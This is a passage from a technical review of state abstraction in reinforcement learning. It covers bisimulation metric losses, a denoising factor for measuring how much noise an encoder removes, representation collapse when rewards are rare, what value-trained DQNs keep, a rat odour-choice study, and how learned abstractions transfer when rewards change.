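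SimSR, by Zang and co-authors (2022), measures the distance between two vectors as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, which always lies between 0 and 2. Luo and colleagues put the upper limit on the true distances in their tasks at 100, 200 or 400, depending on how many times the agent repeats each action. SimSR therefore cannot reproduce every possible distance, so its success may not come from copying the metric accurately.

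### Measuring what an encoder removes

Luo and colleagues used tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated robots and simple machines. In 20 tasks, they added random numbers to the numerical measurements of the machine that the agent received. In the other 14, the agent received images whose background they had replaced with a still picture, a video or random pixels. The background made up between 92.6% and 99.7% of the image.

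They count 370 combinations of task and noise: 200 with added random numbers, 30 in which a fixed matrix also mixed the measurements with the noise, 84 with image backgrounds, and 56 with backgrounds that changed between training and testing. The first group includes one noise level twice, so only 350 combinations are distinct. Most agents trained for about two million steps, with 12 repetitions for each measurement-based combination and five for each image-based one.

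To test the encoder directly, Luo and colleagues introduced the denoising factor. They take an observation from the agent's experience and create a second one with the same task-relevant state but different noise. The average distance between the vectors of such pairs is Pos. The average distance between the vectors of two observations drawn independently from the agent's experience is Neg. The denoising factor is

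DF = (Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos)

If changing the noise moves the vector by 2 on average, and the vectors for independent observations are 10 apart, the factor is 8/12, or about 0.67. The factor is 1 if changing the noise has no effect and the encoder distinguishes at least some states, and 0 if changing the noise moves the vector as far as switching to another observation does.

The denoising factor measures whether an encoder has removed distractors, not whether it has kept everything it should. In the five rooms, an encoder that gives each room its own vector scores 1, but so does one that separates only E from the other rooms. We therefore can't use the factor to determine whether an encoder follows bisimulation or a coarser rule.

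### Strong baselines and the effect of normalisation

SimSR had the best overall results on the measurement-based tasks, in reward and denoising. RAP did best on most image-based tasks. DBC, a common baseline in earlier papers, came last overall. SAC and DeepMDP, which use no metric, were competitive on both kinds of task. Luo and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Tomar and co-authors, where a simple agent with reward prediction and self-prediction also beat DBC.

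RAP's success provides little evidence about metrics. Luo and colleagues kept RAP's published settings, in which the coefficient on the angle between vectors is one millionth, and they note that this "almost disables metric learning".

Grey-scale videos, the most popular distractor, were a weak test because they were not much harder for SAC and DeepMDP than the original plain background. Random pixels were the hardest image background overall. Random numbers greatly reduced scores in some measurement-based tasks. In one task, an agent must swing a pole upright by moving a cart and receives a reward only when it succeeds. SAC averaged 824 out of 1,000 with weak noise but 0 with noise 40 times stronger, while SimSR scored 836 with the weak noise and 844 with the strong noise.

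Much of SimSR's advantage came from parts that other methods could adopt. SimSR scales every vector to length 1, which the other methods did not do on the measurement-based tasks. Luo and colleagues therefore added layer normalisation to the encoder's output, which gives each vector's components mean 0 and variance 1, then applies an adjustable scale and shift. The table gives average rewards at the strongest noise level for two tasks, in which a two-legged robot runs and a robotic finger turns an object.

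| Method | Walker run: before | Walker run: after | Finger turn (hard): before | Finger turn (hard): after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 635 | 535 | 178 | 496 |
| DeepMDP | 348 | 776 | 168 | 926 |
| DBC | 24 | 343 | 98 | 96 |
| DBC-normed | 629 | 760 | 415 | 473 |
| MICo | 456 | 611 | 207 | 335 |
| RAP | 649 | 662 | 111 | 201 |
| SimSR | 761 | 762 | 885 | 917 |

With normalisation, DeepMDP performed about as well as SimSR, although it has no metric loss. SimSR did much worse without the self-prediction loss. These results suggest that self-prediction and normalisation account for most of SimSR's success. Some rankings might change with further tuning, because Luo and colleagues mostly used settings that earlier researchers had chosen for image-based tasks.

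In the harder test, which mixed the measurements with the noise, every agent performed worse as the noise grew, even with layer normalisation. DeepMDP and SimSR were the most robust. Because every input in this test contains both noise and useful information, an encoder has to learn to separate them and cannot remove the noise by ignoring some of its inputs.

### The metric loss on its own

Comparing complete agents cannot isolate the effect of the metric loss, because the agent's own loss and the prediction losses also train the encoder. The denoising factor also depends on the observations an agent encounters, which vary with its policy. Luo and colleagues therefore used the metric loss alone to train a separate encoder that did not influence the agent's behaviour. The encoder learned from experience collected by a SAC agent with layer normalisation. They compared it with encoders trained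 on the same agent's experience through self-prediction, with or without reward prediction.

Across six measurement-based tasks, the metric loss removed some noise, but generally less than self-prediction did. Adding either reward prediction or the metric loss to self-prediction helped little. Layer normalisation greatly improved the encoders trained by self-prediction but helped the metric encoders only modestly. MICo's denoising factor stayed relatively low, as one would expect, since its distance from a state to itself can be positive.

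This is strong evidence that these metric losses add little when the noise is random. But the six tasks may favour self-prediction, because their noise is drawn afresh at every step and so never helps to predict the next vector. A predictable video would be a stricter test. DeepMDP also earned competitive rewards with videos playing in the background, but rewards alone do not show how much information about the video its encoder kept.

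The poor results of the metric losses do not contradict the theory of bisimulation metrics, because none of the five methods trains on the original metric. They use on-policy or MICo-style distances, which do not always remove distractors. Luo and colleagues prove that the on-policy metric may not remove them even when the policy is optimal. If leaving A gave a reward of 9 instead of 1, opening and leaving would have the same value there, so an optimal agent could open in red A and leave in blue A. The immediate rewards would differ by 9, and one state would lead to C while the other led to the terminal state. Red A and blue A would then be 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18 apart, although they are bisimilar.

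The training data add another error because the stored experience includes steps the agent took under earlier policies, while an on-policy distance should use rewards from the current policy. Errors in the learned transition model also affect the targets.

Roh, Bae and Choi (2026), in *PAMD*, address a different problem, the way these methods measure the distance between vectors. A fixed formula treats all parts of the vector space alike, which may make the target distances impossible to match. One could instead train a network to output a distance for any two vectors, but it might learn the right numbers without improving the encoder. Their compromise is

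δ(z, z′) = √( (z − z′)ᵀ G(z, z′) (z − z′) )

where a small network computes the matrix G for each pair of vectors z and z′. G can give more weight to some directions than to others. However, apart from a tiny constant that the code adds for stability, the distance is zero for identical vectors and never exceeds the ordinary straight-line distance. To match a large target, the encoder has to move the vectors apart.

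Roh and colleagues tested this reasoning by freezing an encoder and training only the distance. An unconstrained network still reduced the metric loss rapidly, while PAMD soon stopped improving. When they trained the encoder too, the two reached similar losses. In a walking task, the agent using PAMD earned high rewards, while the agent using the unconstrained network did much worse. A low metric loss is therefore not enough to show that the encoder has learned a useful representation.

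Roh and colleagues also found that PAMD raised the average reward of a version of DBC on all four image-based tasks they tried, for example from 350 to 524 on a task where a simulated cheetah had to run. PAMD kept a clear advantage on this task when coloured natural videos played behind the cheetah. The controlled comparisons are all between metric methods, so they don't show whether PAMD adds anything to normalised self-prediction. Roh and colleagues measured rewards but did not report a denoising factor.

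### Backgrounds that never appeared in training

An encoder can ignore every distractor it saw in training and still respond to a new one. Luo and colleagues tested this with driving videos, using 817 clips for training and 90 others for testing. With grey-scale videos, rewards fell little when the clips changed, even for SAC, which again suggests that the standard test does not require a metric. The drop was larger with coloured videos. All the methods had trouble when they were trained with one still picture as the background and tested with another.

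An agent trained with a single background picture has no evidence that the background can change. Bisimulation does not help, because it compares states within the training environment, and they all have the same background. Zhang and colleagues point out that one training environment may not be enough to find the smallest abstraction that works across environments. They propose training in several environments and looking for features that let the same predictor work in all of them. For example, a robot that has washed dishes in two kitchens with different wallpaper can learn to predict the reward in both without using the wallpaper. The guarantee that this method finds the right variables holds only if the training environments differ in suitable ways.

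Another option is to create the variation artificially. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) alters the training images and trains one part of the vector to stay the same when the image is altered. It adds self-prediction because this part may still contain irrelevant content, such as the robot's shadow. But a shadow moves with the robot and is just as predictable, so self-prediction is not guaranteed to remove it.

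### Collapse when rewards are rare

Metric losses are also weak in tasks where the agent seldom finds a reward. If every stored reward is 0, the reward difference is 0, and each target is only γ times the distance between the predicted next states. Matching the targets therefore shrinks all the distances. If each round multiplied them by 0.99, less than 1% would remain after 500 rounds. Eventually, the encoder would give every observation the same vector.

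Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong analysed this collapse in 2021. The true on-policy distances are also zero for such an agent, so the collapse is not an estimation error, but it leaves the agent unable to distinguish the places it still has to explore. The limit on vector length in DBC-normed does not prevent this, because it only stops distances from growing too large. Self-prediction does not rule it out either, since a constant vector is perfectly predictable. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong's full method also used extra rewards for exploring and inverse dynamics, which means inferring the action from the observations before and after it. Luo and colleagues left both out to isolate the effect of the metric.

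Liang and colleagues prevent the distances from reaching zero by replacing the observed rewards with random samples from a learned reward predictor. The predictor outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and the standard deviation cannot fall below a fixed minimum. Two samples will usually differ, even if neither state has ever produced a reward. If the noise has variance Σ, and c_R and c_T are the weights on the reward and transition terms, they prove that the expected largest distance in a region without rewards is above zero and at most

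(c_R / (1 − c_T)) × (2/√π) × √Σ

A positive distance can be uninformative. If the predictor gives every state the same mean and standard deviation, the expected difference between two samples is the same for every pair, even a state paired with itself. The noise then keeps the targets above zero without indicating which states differ. The predictor's training target in Liang and colleagues' method may provide more useful information. It is the discounted sum of rewards over several steps, so the predictor can distinguish states that are a few steps away from a reward.

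The complete method, TEB, also uses the metric to encourage exploration, by giving the agent a bonus for moving to states that are further from the average of recent experience. On six simulated robot-arm tasks with rare rewards and visual distractions, TEB had higher success rates than the other methods tested, including RAP. It reached 87.9% on a stick-pulling task and 98.4% on one that involves pushing an object back. Liang and colleagues ran each experiment only three times. In a separate comparison on three tasks without the exploration bonus, predicted rewards generally worked better than observed ones.

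Liang and colleagues also tested exploration without rewards in seven mazes. In one, TEB visited 87% of the maze in 100,000 steps, compared with 71% for the best competing method. In another, the figures were 47% and 46%. These tests gave the agent its coordinates and did not train an encoder, so they show that the bonus can help exploration but not that the encoder avoids collapse. The robot-arm tests did use an encoder, but they measured success rates, not how well the encoder removed distractors.

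## What a network trained only on value must keep and may discard

A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network trained with the Q-learning update. In its basic form it has none of the extra losses described above, so only errors in its action values train its encoder. If those values become exact, the encoder must separate states whose action values differ. Whether it also merges states with equal action values is a separate question that needs its own evidence, though people often infer that it does.

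### Sufficient and coarsest abstractions

If a network can compute Q\* exactly from an encoder's output, the encoder is a Q\*-irrelevance abstraction, because the network cannot compute two different values from the same vector. In *Bridging State and History Representations*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) classify earlier methods by the condition the encoder satisfies once the value function is optimal, and they put model-free agents under Q\*-irrelevance. Classic model-based agents also go there, because their value networks do not share an encoder with the model.

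Q\*-irrelevance forbids merging certain states but doesn't require merging any. In the five-room example, the encoder must separate C, D and E from each other and from A and B. It can divide the four states of A and B in any of 15 ways, and it can merge or separate the two colours of each other room, which gives 15 × 2³ = 120 permitted partitions. The coarsest has four classes. The finest has ten, one for each state, so an encoder that copies the whole observation is also a Q\*-irrelevance abstraction. Ni and colleagues' classification therefore establishes the minimum that a value-trained encoder can keep, but not how much more it keeps.

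Even this minimum applies only when the network's values are exact. If a network's action values are all within ε of Q\*, it can merge states whose true values differ by up to 2ε. A network with errors of 0.45 could give A and E the same vector, since opening is worth 9 in one and 8.1 in the other.

### Which details the training signal reaches

Sathish, Goyal and Diddigi (2025), in *Learning Distinguishable Representations in Deep Q-Networks for Linear Transfer*, describe a DQN as an encoder followed by a linear function. The last hidden layer produces a vector z, and the output layer multiplies it by a matrix W with one row for each action:

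Q = Wz

Suppose the agent takes action a, and the Q-learning target is y. If w_a is the row of W for that action, the loss is ½(y − w_a · z)², and the direction in which z should move to reduce it is

(y − w_a · z) w_a

This is a multiple of w_a, so the training signal that reaches z always lies in the row space of W. A change in z orthogonal to every row of W does not affect any action value.

For example, let z have three components, and let W read the value of opening from the first and the value of leaving from the second. The encoder could represent red A as (9, 1, 1) and blue A as (9, 1, 0), with the wall colour in the third component. If the first component for red A were 8 instead of 9, an update would raise it and leave the third unchanged. Erasing the colour would not reduce the loss. A fourth component could record whether the agent is in A or B, also without affecting the loss.

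With four actions and a vector of 128 components, the output layer ignores at least 124 independent directions. The encoder's output along these directions can still change during training. All observations share the encoder's weights, so an update that corrects one action value may also alter other parts of the vector. Training also changes W, so a direction that it ignores now may affect the values later.

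### What could remove the remaining detail

A very narrow network could not represent extra detail. If z had only two components in the five rooms and W were invertible, z would equal W⁻¹Q, so states with the same action values would have the same vector. But a third component would be enough to give all ten states different vectors, since a single number can take ten values. Width alone therefore forces states with the same action values to share a vector only if the vector has no more components than there are actions.

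A limit on the number of classes is more effective. In *Return-Based Contrastive Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) analyse an encoder that assigns each state-action pair to one of N classes. They train it to predict whether two pairs will produce similar returns (discounted sums of rewards). They point out that N has to be smaller than the number of pairs, since the encoder could otherwise give every pair its own class. The encoder in an ordinary DQN produces continuous vectors and has no such limit.

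Regularisation can remove detail even from a wide network. The usual form is weight decay, which adds a penalty on the squares of the weights to the loss. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, explain what happens without it in a simplified model that treats the internal vectors as free variables. If the columns of Y are the targets and the columns of H are the vectors for the same inputs, then H fits the targets exactly whenever

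H = W†Y + (I − W†W)Z

W† is the pseudoinverse of W, which here gives the shortest vector that produces each target. Z can be any matrix, and multiplying it by I − W†W leaves only the part that W maps to zero. In the three-component example, the first term gives (9, 1, 0) for both colours of A and both colours of B. The second term can add the colour, the room or anything else.

If the loss also penalises the size of H, the second term adds to the penalty without improving the fit, so the best solution drops it. Inputs with the same targets then get the same vector. With Q\* values as targets, the result would be the coarsest Q\*-irrelevance abstraction.

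Trained networks show a similar effect. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, trained networks on six datasets to predict robot actions, driving controls or a person's age. The last layer's vectors lay almost entirely in the row space of W when the networks were trained with a small amount of weight decay, but not when they were trained without it. Rangamani and Unal found that this collapse can extend to several layers below the last one. On a driving task, a network with a weight decay of 0.005 collapsed, while networks with 0.0005 or less did not, although they too had low training and test errors. The accuracy of a network's predictions therefore does not determine how much other information it keeps.

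These experiments used supervised learning, where the correct targets are available from the start and never change. A DQN computes its targets from its own estimates, so the results may not apply to it. Earlier layers can also retain detail that the last layer has lost, so whether the encoder has discarded a detail depends on which layer we count as its output.

The size of the initial weights also affects how visible the ignored details remain. If the encoder is a single linear layer and W is fixed, each update changes z only within the row space of W and leaves the rest of z unchanged. Suppose the random initial weights separate red A and blue A by a distance of 1 in a direction that W ignores. Training preserves that distance. With initial weights a hundred times smaller, the distance would be 0.01, and the colour difference would be very small compared with the differences created by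 training.

Researchers call training "rich" if it substantially reshapes a network's internal vectors and "lazy" if it leaves them mostly unchanged. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) reports that rich networks, which started with small weights, ignored irrelevant inputs, while lazy ones projected every input at random into the hidden layer. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) analyzes deep linear networks mathematically and finds that the relative scale of the initial weights in different layers determines whether the representation becomes specific to the task. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reports that scaling a network's output has a similar effect, with a smaller scale encouraging rich training and a larger one encouraging lazy training. None of these findings concerns networks that learn from their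 own value estimates.

Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, argues that deep reinforcement learning agents are prone to memorising because their early targets lack structure. The five rooms suggest how early targets could leave lasting distinctions. Opening in B has a target of 9 from the first visit, while opening in A has a target of 0.9 times the estimated value of C, which may start near 0. The network therefore first learns to separate A from B. Once it has learned the value of C, both targets are 9, but the network can match them by changing only the parts of the two vectors that W reads. The loss does not require it to undo the rest of the separation.

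The two colours of A, by contrast, have the same average target throughout training. If this reasoning is correct, a value-trained network should merge bisimilar states more readily than states that only end up with the same Q\* values.

### What self-prediction adds

Ni and colleagues also prove what happens when an encoder supports exact Q\* values and satisfies the self-prediction condition exactly. The expected reward is then recoverable from the values, although no part of the network was trained to predict it:

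R_z(z, a) = Q(z, a) − γ E[max_a′ Q(z′, a′)]

Here E is the average over the vectors z′ that can follow z and a. The formula is the Bellman equation solved for the reward. It works because the value of the next state depends only on z′, and the probabilities of z′ depend only on z and a.

For opening in A, the formula gives 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. For opening in B, it gives 9 − 0.9 × 0 = 9, because the episode ends and the terminal state has value 0. Both rewards are correct, but only because the encoder gives A and B different vectors. C and the terminal state must have different vectors because their values differ, so if A and B shared a vector, it would not determine which vector follows opening. With equal weights on the two rooms, the formula would then give 9 − 0.9 × ½ × 10 = 4.5, the same false reward as in the earlier abstract MDP.

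Self-prediction therefore rules out every partition that groups a state of A with a state of B. Of the 120 partitions that Q\*-irrelevance permits, only the 32 bisimulations remain. The encoder has to keep more information, but it still does not have to discard any.

The theorem led Ni and colleagues to build an agent that adds only a self-prediction loss to ordinary model-free training. They tested it on 20 MiniGrid tasks, small grid worlds in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings and is rewarded only for completing the task. On average, it learned faster than a version whose encoder was trained on reward prediction and self-prediction but not on the value loss. It also learned faster than R2D2, a Q-learning agent with memory and no extra loss.

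In another experiment, Ni and colleagues tested whether agents learn to ignore noise by adding between 16 and 256 random numbers to the observations of simulated robots. An agent trained without a prediction loss has no reason to represent these numbers, while one that predicts its whole next observation has to account for them. Yet the agent without a prediction loss generally earned less reward than the one that predicted everything, and self-prediction did best. This shows that an agent may not benefit from being free to ignore something, but not how much noise remained in the vectors, since the experiment measured reward. In Luo and colleagues' tests, however, the value-based agent SAC coped well with some of the distractors.

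### Similarity in value-trained networks

Liu and colleagues found in 2021 that good encoders gave similar vectors to state-action pairs with similar returns. They cautioned that an agent's ordinary loss might not produce such an encoder, and added a loss that trained the encoder to distinguish pairs with different returns. In 2016, Zahavy and co-authors had interpreted DQN representations by grouping states in space and time.

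Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*. They used a branching maze from an earlier study of mice, in which an agent makes six left-or-right choices to reach a goal. The agent saw the maze from above and received a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. They trained one network as a DQN and an otherwise identical one with PPO, which adjusts the policy directly and learns state values only as an aid. Both networks learned to solve the maze.

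Halvagal and colleagues then recorded each network's internal vector for every state, subtracted the average vector, and computed the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. They compared the average over all pairs with the similarity of two kinds of pairs: those equivalent under an MDP homomorphism, which can match different actions in the two states, and those that shared an optimal action.

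| Training method | Pairs equivalent under a homomorphism | Pairs with the same optimal action |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | high similarity | low similarity |
| PPO | low similarity | high similarity |

The two groups of pairs overlap too little to explain the difference. Of all pairs, 2.4% were equivalent under the homomorphism and 30% shared an optimal action. Only 5% of the pairs that shared an optimal action were also equivalent.

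DQN and PPO differ in their training data as well as their loss. A DQN reuses experience from earlier policies, while PPO learns from its current one. Halvagal and colleagues therefore trained a third network with Deep SARSA, which learns action values from its current policy. In a smaller maze, its similarities resembled those of the DQN, which supports their conclusion that the learning objective matters more than the source of the data. They also found that each method's characteristic pattern appeared before its performance peaked.

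The pattern was weaker in two other tasks, where no exact homomorphism was available and the comparison used mirrored states instead. In CartPole, a pole-balancing task, only the DQN gave mirrored states more similar vectors than it gave random pairs, but both networks gave similar vectors to states with the same chosen action. In the video game Pong, the DQN's similarity for mirrored states was only slightly above the baseline.

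A network can give two states very similar representations and still distinguish them. Suppose two states are mirror images, so that moving east in one is equivalent to moving north in the other. Their best actions have the same value, but the action values are swapped, so Q\*-irrelevance does not allow them to merge. An encoder could represent the states as (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the network could compute the value of moving east as the sum of the components and the value of moving north as the first minus the second. East and north would then be worth 11 and 9 in one state, and 9 and 11 in the other. The vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.98, yet the network chooses correctly in both states. In the maze, 38% of the equivalent pairs did not share an optimal action, so a network that solved the maze had to keep some difference between the states in each of those pairs.

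The maze also cannot separate the effect of equal values from that of equivalent dynamics because, as Halvagal and colleagues note, the structure of its value function coincides with the homomorphism. A stronger test would include states like A and B, which have the same action values but lead to different places. If a DQN gave such states nearly the same vector, at least as similar as the vectors it gives bisimilar states, this would be evidence that it approaches the coarsest abstraction. Halvagal and colleagues also trained their networks with AdamW, an algorithm with built-in weight decay, so the loss on values may not be the only cause of the similarity.

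Correlation also has limits as a measure of similarity. Sathish and colleagues observed that a standard DQN can produce highly correlated vectors for different states, and they added a penalty that reduces these correlations. But vectors can be highly correlated even though none are merged, if they all share a large pattern and each has a small difference. Halvagal and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting the average vector.

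Ni and colleagues measured rank, the number of independent directions that a set of vectors occupies. The estimated rank of R2D2's 128-component vectors fell during training on the MiniGrid tasks, which shows that training without an extra loss can simplify a representation considerably. States can still remain distinguishable at low rank. For example, ten states at different points on one line through the origin have a rank of 1.

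Researchers can also train a small separate network, called a probe, to read a particular detail from an agent's internal vectors. Probes have recovered details that some trained agents did not need for their task. A successful probe shows that the detail is present in the vectors, but not that the agent uses it.

### Do rats merge equivalent trials?

Animals also learn from reward without being told which situations are equivalent. Song, Takahashi and colleagues (2022), in *Minimal cross-trial generalization in learning the representation of an odor-guided choice task*, examined whether rats merge such situations. In each trial, a rat smelled one of three odours and then chose between a left and a right well. One odour meant that only the left well would give a reward, another that only the right well would, and the third that either would. When a well gave a reward, the reward's size and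 delay depended only on the well. One well's reward was better, either because it came sooner or because it was two drops of sugar solution instead of one, and the better side changed several times in a session.

A rat could therefore use forced trials to learn which well to pick when it had a free choice. Choosing the left well after the "left" odour and choosing it after the "free" odour lead to the same reward, so a learner could merge them. Song and colleagues compared two models by fitting them to the choices of 22 rats. The four-state model merges such pairs, while the six-state model learns separately about every combination of odour and well.

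The six-state model fitted much better overall, and the four-state model fitted better for only one rat. A mixed model allowed what a rat learned in one type of trial to carry over to the other. In that model, the group's average learning rate was between 0.22 and 0.28, while the carry-over rate was between 0 and 0.01. A separate analysis of the choices was consistent with these results. After a rat had picked the worse well in a free trial, additional rewarded forced trials did not make its next free choice more accurate.

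The equivalent choices had the same consequences as well as the same value, so even a strict rule like bisimulation would have allowed the rats to merge them. But the rats had little to gain from merging, which in simulations sped up learning after each change but earned only about 0.05 more drops per trial. Song and colleagues suggest that the simpler six-state representation may be a reasonable use of limited mental resources. Their behavioural evidence shows that most rats did not share what they learned across trial types, but it does not show how the rats' brains represented the odours. Rats that relied more on the merged states earned more, and this reliance was slightly stronger in later sessions, so some merging may develop with experience.

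## What happens to the discarded detail when the reward changes

An agent that has merged two states cannot treat them differently, even if a new reward requires it. Suppose the only change to the five-room example is that opening in room B now pays 0 instead of 9. Leaving, which pays 1, becomes the better action in B. It also becomes the better action in E, where opening leads to B and is now worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. An agent that uses the coarsest bisimulation has to learn new values, but it can still represent them because each room has its own class.

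The coarsest Q\*-irrelevant partition puts A and B in one class, although opening is now worth 9 in A and 0 in B. With equal weights, opening in the merged class has the value 0.9 × ½ × 10 = 4.5. The agent therefore opens in both rooms and gets nothing in B, where leaving yields 1. The error also affects E, where the agent expects 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05 from opening, so it moves to B and again gets nothing. If nearly all the weight lay on B, the agent would leave both rooms and get 1 instead of 9 in A. No choice of weights helps, because the two rooms now require different actions.

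States in a Q\* class can stop having equal Q\* values even if their own rewards stay the same. If the reward for opening in C is 20 instead of 10, opening in A is worth 18, while opening in B is still worth 9. This particular change doesn't make the agent's choices worse, since opening is still the best action in both rooms, but a single value estimate can no longer be correct for both.

Some new rewards also split the bisimulation classes. If every action beside a red wall gives an extra reward of 1, the two colours of each room have different rewards, and both bisimulation and Q\*-irrelevance must keep all ten states separate. An agent that ignores the colour still acts optimally, because the bonus is the same for both actions. But if the only bonus is 20 for leaving beside a red wall, leaving C gives 21 or 1, depending on the colour, and opening gives 10. An agent that sees the colour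 then gets an average of 15.5 in C, while an agent that ignores it averages at most 11.

### Which new rewards a bisimulation survives

A bisimulation remains a bisimulation under any new reward that, for each action, is the same for all states in a class. The definition requires states in a class to have equal rewards for every action and equal probabilities of reaching each class. The new reward meets the first condition by assumption, and the second does not depend on the reward. Merged states therefore have equal optimal action values under the new reward too, and an optimal policy of the new abstract MDP is optimal in the original MDP with the new reward. If the new reward differs within a class for some action, the first condition fails and the partition is no longer a bisimulation.

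The old partition may be finer than the new reward requires. If every reward became 0, a single class would be enough. For the same reason, the partition can also be kept when the transitions change, as long as merged states still have equal probabilities of reaching each class. For example, an agent could keep the five classes if opening in A led to D instead of C.

Q\*-irrelevance has no such rule. Once the reward for opening in B becomes 0, rooms A and B both give 0 for opening and 1 for leaving. The new reward is constant on the class {A, B}, but the class is no longer valid because the rooms lead to different places. Q\*-irrelevance could ignore that difference before only because the old rewards offset it.

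The protection the rule offers depends on how similar the tasks are. A reward function for the ten states consists of twenty numbers, one for each pair of state and action. If the reward doesn't depend on wall colour, ten numbers are enough to specify it, and we can change any of them without affecting the bisimulation. But if we drew all twenty numbers at random from a continuous range, the two colours of a room would almost certainly receive different rewards. Only the partition that merges no states is safe for every reward function. Lehnert and colleagues point out that this partition preserves information other tasks might need but gives the agent no guidance on where to generalise.

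### Reusing a choice of variables

An agent can reuse a list of the variables that mattered in earlier tasks instead of reusing classes. GATA, a procedure proposed by Walsh and colleagues, solves several source tasks, applies one of the merging rules to each, and checks which variables the agent can ignore without merging states that the rule separates. A variable stays on the list if it matters in any source task. In a new task, the agent uses only the listed variables and learns the values from scratch.

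Walsh and colleagues illustrate this with a family of grid worlds. Each state has a horizontal position X, a vertical position Y, a colour and a counter. The agent can move, raise the counter for a penalty of 1, or raise the colour for a penalty of 1 plus the current colour number. Colour and counter each take d possible values, and d varies from task to task.

| Rule | Variables kept | Growth of the state space with d |
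|---|---|---|
| none | X, Y, colour, counter | d² |
| Q\*-irrelevance | X, Y, colour | d |
| a\*-irrelevance | X, Y | none |
| π\*-irrelevance | X | none |

Q\*-irrelevance keeps the colour because the value of raising it depends on the current colour. The colour affects neither the best action nor that action's value, so a\*-irrelevance drops it. With d = 100, each grid position has 10,000 combinations of colour and counter. Q\*-irrelevance reduces these to 100, and a\*-irrelevance reduces them to one.

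π\*-irrelevance produces the smallest state space, but planning with X alone yields a suboptimal policy in the new tasks, for the reasons given earlier. The other two rules preserve an optimal policy if there are enough source tasks. Walsh and colleagues warn that with few source tasks, or an unusual new one, the list may omit a variable that the agent needs.

This example is favourable to Q\*-irrelevance because the tasks differ only in d. It shows that value-based abstractions can transfer within a family of similar problems, but it doesn't show that they still work when the goal changes.

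### Combination locks

In *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lehnert and Littman (2019) tested what happens when the goal changes. They compared Q\*-irrelevance with what they call reward-predictive abstractions, which preserve the expected rewards for every sequence of actions. They proved that classes of merged states form a bisimulation if each class has its own label, and the label and action correctly predict the next reward and the probabilities of the next labels. If the encoder instead produces arbitrary vectors, it can merge states that have the same expected rewards but are not bisimilar.

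The training task is a lock with three dials, each showing a digit from 0 to 4. The agent has one action per dial. The right dial is broken and spins at random. The agent receives a reward of 1 when the left and middle dials both show 4. The lock has 125 states, which a bisimulation can reduce to 25 by ignoring the right dial.

Lehnert and Littman then used the resulting classes for Q-learning on two new locks. In both, the left dial turns the other way. In the first, the right dial is still broken, and the lock opens when the left dial shows 2 and the middle dial shows 3. In the second, the middle dial is broken instead, and the lock opens when the left dial shows 2 and the right dial shows 3. The table compares the learning speed with that of Q-learning on all 125 states, averaged over 20 runs.

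| Classes used | Right dial still broken | Middle dial broken instead |
|---|---|---|
| hand-coded, ignoring the broken dial | much faster | much faster |
| Q\*-irrelevant in the training task | slower | slower |
| reward-predictive in the training task | almost as fast as hand-coded | slower |

The Q\* classes fail because they preserve the agent's distance from the old combination but discard the digits on the dials. On the training lock, the state with a left digit of 2 and a middle digit of 2 is four turns from the reward, as is the state with a left digit of 1 and a middle digit of 3. In both states, turning either of these dials brings the agent one step closer, so each action has the same value in both and Q\*-irrelevance merges them. On the first new lock, the agent should turn only the middle dial in one of these states and only the left dial in the other.

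The reward-predictive classes slow learning on the second lock because they ignore the right dial, which now matters. They can still represent an optimal policy, in which the agent turns the left dial until it shows 2 and then turns the right dial until the lock opens, without needing to see the right dial. Learning therefore seems to be slow because the agent learns this policy from distorted values.

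A later experiment with a similar lock, in Lehnert, Frank and Littman's *Reward-Predictive Clustering* (2022), had the opposite result. The lock's dials had ten digits, and the agent saw images of handwritten numbers. The algorithm, a neural version of partition refinement, first groups images by predicted reward, then repeatedly splits the groups according to which groups the agent is likely to visit later. It found the correct 100 classes, after less than 0.5% of the data was set aside as spurious classes. The researchers trained an encoder to assign each image to its class, froze it, and let a DQN agent learn only the final layer in three new tasks.

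In the first task, one action swapped the left and middle digits. In the second, the middle dial turned the other way. In the third, the left dial was broken instead of the right one. The winning combination changed in all three. Over 20 runs per task, the agent with the frozen encoder outperformed both a randomly initialised DQN and one pre-trained on the training task. The pre-trained DQN could adjust all its weights, but it generally did worse than the randomly initialised one because it had to unlearn its old behaviour, which it repeated at first.

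The frozen encoder's advantage was largest with the broken left dial, even though the encoder ignored the right dial, which now mattered. Lehnert, Frank and Littman explain that the agent learned to set the middle dial to 9 and then keep turning the right dial. The same kind of policy would have worked on the smaller lock. They add that the agent tended to repeat the first action that had proved useful, because its action values started near zero and it soon stopped exploring at random. An abstraction that is wrong for a new reward can therefore help or hurt, depending on the task and how the agent learns.

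### From columns to a guitar

Value-based classes fail in the same way in navigation tasks. In another test, Lehnert and Littman reduced a ten-by-ten grid to 50 classes, either by joining neighbouring squares or by joining squares with similar Q\* values. Joining by Q\* value merged two corners of the grid because they were about equally far from a goal. When the goals and barriers moved, these corners required different actions, and the agent using these classes had still not finished the task after 5,000 steps. The agent that used classes of neighbouring squares finished quickly.

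A repeat of the comparison used learned abstractions and 20 random data sets of each size. With the reward-predictive abstraction, the agent often needed less data to find a route of at most 22 steps than a model-based agent without an abstraction did. With the value-based abstraction, the agent almost always failed to find such a route.

Lehnert and colleagues also tested whether this depends on the learning algorithm by trying every possible abstraction of some small tasks. They began with versions of the earlier three-by-three grid that reward different columns. Merging all nine squares works when the reward is in the right-hand column, but if the reward moves to the middle column, the agent must know which side of that column it is on. Grouping the squares by column works for both tasks.

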